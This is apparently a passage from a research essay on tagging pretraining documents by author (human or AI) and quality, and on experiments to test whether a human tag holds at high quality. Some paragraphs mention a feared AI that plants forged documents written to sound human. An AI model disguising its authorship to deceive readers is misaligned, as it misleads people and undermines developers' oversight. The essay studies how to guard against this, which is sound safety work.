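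A stronger human tag yields human authorship only to the extent that authorship is visible in the writing and the corpus contains human documents of the requested quality. Beyond that, it yields human style, which token-by-token guidance exaggerates. None of these experiments used an authorship tag on text, but the theory and the examples of the fashion blog and the enthusiastic chatbot all suggest this.

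Extra strength may even make things worse if the documents come from the kind of AI that Hubinger and colleagues fear, one that plants documents for people to read, because it would take care to sound human. If the network gives the AI's forgeries a 99% chance of a human tag, and an eccentric but genuine human essay 90%, each additional unit of strength raises the odds of getting a forgery rather than the essay by another 10%.

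## How could the human tag be tested and made safer to use?

No published pretraining run seems to have withheld a combination of author and quality, although one may exist. In the closest experiment, Riley and colleagues asked a translation model for natural French from original English. The training data was meant to lack that combination, but the classifier that labeled the data probably let some examples in by mistake. A test that avoids this problem isn't hard to design.

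### A grid with one cell withheld

Suppose an experimenter collects 50 million human documents from before language models became common, and has several AI systems write 50 million more on the same subjects. They sort all the documents into four quality levels, tag each one with its level and whether a human or an AI wrote it, and remove the human documents at the top level. The AI documents must cover all four levels for a network trained on this data to learn what the quality tag changes when the author tag stays the same.

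The top level has to be one that people do reach, say the best 5% of human documents, so that there are real documents to compare the output with. The experiment therefore tests only whether a network can combine the two tags. A failure would be a bad sign for requests that pair the human tag with a superhuman quality level, but a success wouldn't show that those requests work.

The experimenter trains models on three versions of the corpus:

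| Version | Human documents at the top level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Removed and replaced by other human documents | The test itself |
| Full | Kept, with both tags | Shows how well the model does when nothing is missing |
| Untagged | Kept, without tags | Shows whether the model lacks the skill or only the pairing |

The full version matters because asking for two things at once lowers performance anyway. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of control in their test of English commands.

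The experimenter also tags some AI documents as human, creating versions of the data with label error rates of 0%, 0.1% and 1%. If 10% of the AI documents are at the top level and the errors are random, about 5,000 documents at the 0.1% rate and 50,000 at the 1% rate carry both the human tag and the top level. In the withheld version, these are the only documents with both tags, so an ideal predictor given both tags should always write as an AI. The full version also has 2.5 million real human documents with both tags, so the predictor should write as an AI about 0.2% or 2% of the time, respectively.

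With clean labels, the withheld version doesn't determine the answer, so the output depends on how the network generalises. If the model writes as an AI just as often with clean labels as with 1% errors, a shortcut is the likely cause, as it was for the translation models that ignored the language tag. The third quality level is a stronger check because it has plenty of human documents, so a model that writes as an AI there more often than the labels justify is not making a sensible inference.

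To check whether the model is imitating AI documents mislabelled as human, the experimenter can also put an invented place name in each of these documents and nowhere else. If the name appears in text that the model writes under the human tag, the model is imitating those documents, even if the prose looks human.

Testing every combination of three corpora, three error rates and three model sizes, with three repeats each, would take 81 training runs. At 100 billion tokens each, these runs would use about 50 times the data the main MeCo model was trained on. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* had the compute for only one run per setting, and its trend across model sizes was noisy. Varying the error rate at just one model size, and the model size at just one error rate, would cut the number of runs to 45.

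### Cheaper versions

The artificial language in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* would suit a pilot test. One of its five steps could stand for the author and another for the quality. The experimenter would withhold from training every sentence with one pair of choices at those steps, which removes 8 of the 32 grammars. A standard parsing algorithm can check whether a sentence obeys a given grammar, so the pilot needs no quality scorer or authorship classifier. But the choices at different steps are independent by design, which makes the task easier than combining authorship with quality in real text.

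Chess is a little closer to the real problem. The experimenter would withhold human games by players rated above 2400 and keep engine games at every strength. They could then measure the model's strength by playing it against engines, and compare its moves with those in the withheld human games. They could also ask the same model to play as a human rated 3300, a rating no human has reached.

### Measuring quality and authorship

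The software that assigned the quality levels shouldn't also grade the output. For example, the educational scores that Fan and colleagues used come from a model trained on 410,000 web pages that Llama 3 70B had graded. Such a model may give higher scores to prose that resembles Llama's, so some AI documents could reach the top level because of their style. People who don't know which model wrote a text would be better judges, and tasks with checkable answers would be a better test still.

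Authorship should be measured with a classifier that wasn't used to build the corpus. Standard detectors only assess who wrote the prose. *IdeaLens* (2026) tries to detect where the ideas came from, although its training labels only describe the prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* gives a general-purpose model a single document and asks it to judge the ideas and the prose separately, estimating the share of each that an AI produced. An experimenter should collect both judgements.

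A classifier can also learn something other than authorship. *MELD* (2026), which presents a detector of AI text, found that human passages from scientific preprints often kept line breaks from their source files, while AI rewrites usually didn't. It removed or inserted line breaks at random in both groups, and added typos and filler words to some of the AI examples.

Topics cause the same problem. Riley and colleagues worried that their classifier might use subjects such as American politics to recognise French text translated from English. They trained another classifier on French sentences and versions of them that a machine had translated into English and back, so that both groups had the same content. It scored 0.68 on their accuracy measure, compared with 0.81 for the first. Some of the first classifier's skill may have come from topics, though text translated twice may also be harder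 to spot for other reasons. The AI documents in the grid should therefore cover the same subjects as the human ones.

The classifier's error rate on the withheld human documents serves as a baseline. For example, it might label 95% of the top AI documents AI-written but also 15% of the withheld human ones, perhaps because excellent prose is unusually polished. If it labels 47% of the model's output AI-written, then about 40% of the output is AI-like, since 40% of 95 plus 60% of 15 is 47. If the model imitated the best human writers perfectly, the classifier would still label about 15% of its output AI-written.

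A single score can miss a partial failure. When Riley and colleagues asked a translation model for natural French, its vocabulary became slightly more varied, but its sentence lengths still followed the English as closely as before. They suggest that the model never learned to restructure sentences because every training pair had a translation on one side. The human tag could also change a model's word choice but leave the structure of its arguments machine-like.

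### Reading the model's belief

A developer can also measure the model's own estimate of the tag if the metadata is inserted at random points in documents, as Hubinger and colleagues propose. This placement trains the model to predict the tag from the text so far. The developer can then add the marker's opening token after a passage and read off the probabilities of "human" and "AI".

This only works if the training loss covers the tag's tokens. A method like MeCo leaves them out, so the model is never trained to predict tags, and the probabilities it gives after the opening token mean very little. The model may still have learned to distinguish who wrote the text. A developer can test this by comparing how probable the text is under each tag, as Keskar and colleagues did, but not by reading the model's tag predictions.

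Including the tags in the loss can work very well. When Fan and colleagues gave the opening marker to a model that had learned to predict two-digit quality scores, it predicted them with high accuracy.

The position of the tag matters too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trained a large model with 11 billion active parameters, placing tags for each document's type, language, subject area and source before the text. The loss included these tags for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens and excluded them afterward. Because the tags came before the text, including them in the loss would have taught the model how common each tag is, but not how to infer one from a document.

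Training a model to predict tags can reduce its general ability. The model that predicted two-digit scores did no better than standard training on Fan and colleagues' tests, and they suspect that training put too much weight on the scores. Predicting an authorship tag with only two values should interfere less.

If a training document carries the same tag at the top and in the middle, the network can also learn to copy the first one, and will then output "human" for anything below a human tag. The developer can avoid this by placing only one tag in each training document and deleting the tag at the top of the output before asking for the estimate.

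Suppose AIs wrote half of the corpus, and the model gives a 95% probability of an AI tag when it sees its own text without the tag at the top. The text alone gives odds of 19 to 1 that an AI wrote it. If 0.1% of human tags are wrong, an ideal predictor that also sees the human tag should put the odds at 19 to 999, about a 2% chance of an AI. A model that still continues as an AI is giving the tag too little weight.

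The model estimates which tag the collectors would give a text, even if that tag is wrong about the author. If they tagged every skilled AI imitation as human, the model will correctly predict a human tag for such text. Only the invented place name, or another sign the experimenter planted, could show that an AI wrote it.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The three measurements together should distinguish the four outcomes when the user asks for top human work.

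| Outcome | Output quality | Authorship classifier | Model's estimate of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag holds | Close to the model trained on the full grid | Close to its score for the withheld human documents | Human |
| Override | As high as the top AI documents | Close to its score for AI documents | AI |
| Quality falls back | Close to the human documents one level down | Close to its score for ordinary human documents | Human |
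| The text breaks down | Below every level | Unreliable | Changes from sample to sample |

The fallback is the hardest result to interpret, because the best human documents left in the corpus are one level below the quality requested. The network may have learned that people don't write any better, or it may be unable to write better itself. If a model trained on the untagged version does produce top human work, then the network can use such documents once it has read them, and the fallback isn't caused by never having seen the two tags together.

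The measurements can also disagree. If the classifier labels a text as AI-written but the model predicts a human tag, the model may be imitating people badly and be unable to detect it. In the opposite case, the model may be detecting habits of AI writing that the classifier misses, which would be a reason to distrust the output.

### Asking for less

A designer can avoid most of the problem by asking only for work that people can produce, the same limit that Hubinger and colleagues set for careful conditioning. Users would need another technique to get work from the model that goes beyond that limit.

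The main objection is that "possible for a human" is too loose a limit. In the earlier corpus of a billion human-tagged documents, 100 people had reached the rare quality, but an ideal predictor asked for that quality would write as an AI 91% of the time. To keep the chance of an AI author under 1% when 0.1% of the tags are wrong, the requested quality can be at most about ten times as common among AI documents as among human ones.

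A user who doesn't know this ratio can still avoid pointless risk. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how much the output improves at each step, and stopping when it no longer does. Here is a made-up example with a 0.1% label error rate:

| Requested score | Measured quality | How many times more common among AI documents | Chance of an AI author |
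|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7.0 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 7.8 | 20 | 2% |
| 9 | 7.9 | 200 | 17% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10,000 | 91% |

This model can't do much better than quality level 8, so asking for 9 or 10 mostly adds the risk of an AI author. Finding this limit requires careful evaluation at each level, starting from the lowest, because Hubinger and colleagues want to avoid even looking at what a malign AI would write.

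This rule depends only on quality. If a request for 9 had produced work of quality 8.8, a user following the rule would continue, even if the improvement came from the model switching to an AI author. The rule is therefore useful for a weak model, but with a strong one the user also needs a fixed limit on the request or a check on authorship.

### Removing AI text

Developers could delete AI documents from the corpus instead of tagging them. Hubinger and colleagues hope a network trained this way would know that AIs exist but learn that their writing never appears in its data. They point out that a single AI document left in the corpus would contradict that rule, and that nobody can yet control which rule a network learns from filtered data. AI ideas in human prose would also get past the filter.

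Filtering out AI documents relies on the same judgements as tagging documents by author. If half of a billion documents are by AIs and a detector misses 1 in 100 of those, 5 million AI documents remain among the 505 million that pass the filter. Tagging with the same detector would label the same 5 million as human. However, filtering gives the network much less practice at writing like an AI.

Deleting AI documents also removes whatever the network could have learned from them, and the evidence on how useful that is is mixed. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance fell as the share of synthetic text in pretraining rose. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found harm even from small shares. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports substantial benefits from the right kind of synthetic text in the right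 proportion, but textbook-style text written entirely by a model notably raised the loss on other kinds of text. If AIs write most of the best work in a corpus, deleting that work would probably lower the quality of what the model can write under any tag. *Strong Model Collapse* recommends preserving and labelling real data, which a developer can do without deleting anything.

### Filling the empty cell

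If people can do the requested work, the developer can collect or commission more of it. Adding 10,000 verified documents to the 100 superb human ones in the earlier corpus would raise the share of such work in an ideal predictor's output from 5% to 83%. Producing them would take the time of some of the best writers and researchers in the world, and the documents would have to cover many subjects for the network to learn more than a few examples.

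Repeating the 100 existing documents 100 times would be far cheaper and would in theory give the same odds, but the network might memorise them. Riley and colleagues repeated the German pairs tagged as natural until they matched the other group in number, and their German model still did badly. The main objection to adding examples of the missing combination is that this can't work for superhuman quality, because no real examples exist.

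### Lowering the label error rate

At five minutes each, the three million checks needed to show an error rate below one in a million would take one person 125 years. The collector could instead check just the documents that carry both the human tag and the top score. The earlier corpus has about 2,100 of these, so even at an hour each, one person could check them in about a year. If the checks caught 99% of the AI documents, the odds for a remaining document would change from 10 to 1 in favour of an AI author to 10 to 1 in favour of a human one.

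Of these precautions, this one probably gives the most benefit for the effort for work at the top of the human range. It doesn't help with a network that follows a shortcut, which is why the grid includes a version with clean labels. Tags assigned by a crude rule can also make output worse. Riley and colleagues tagged French as natural when it was long relative to the English. Requesting natural output then lowered BLEU from 43.6 to 36.2 on text that was originally French, where natural output should score higher.

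The main objection to checking documents by their text alone is that checkers will miss the AI documents that read most like human ones, which are the most worrying to leave among the human-tagged examples. The collector therefore needs evidence of where each document came from. The easiest evidence to get is a reliable publication date from before capable language models existed, but relying on such dates limits the human examples to what people knew at the time.
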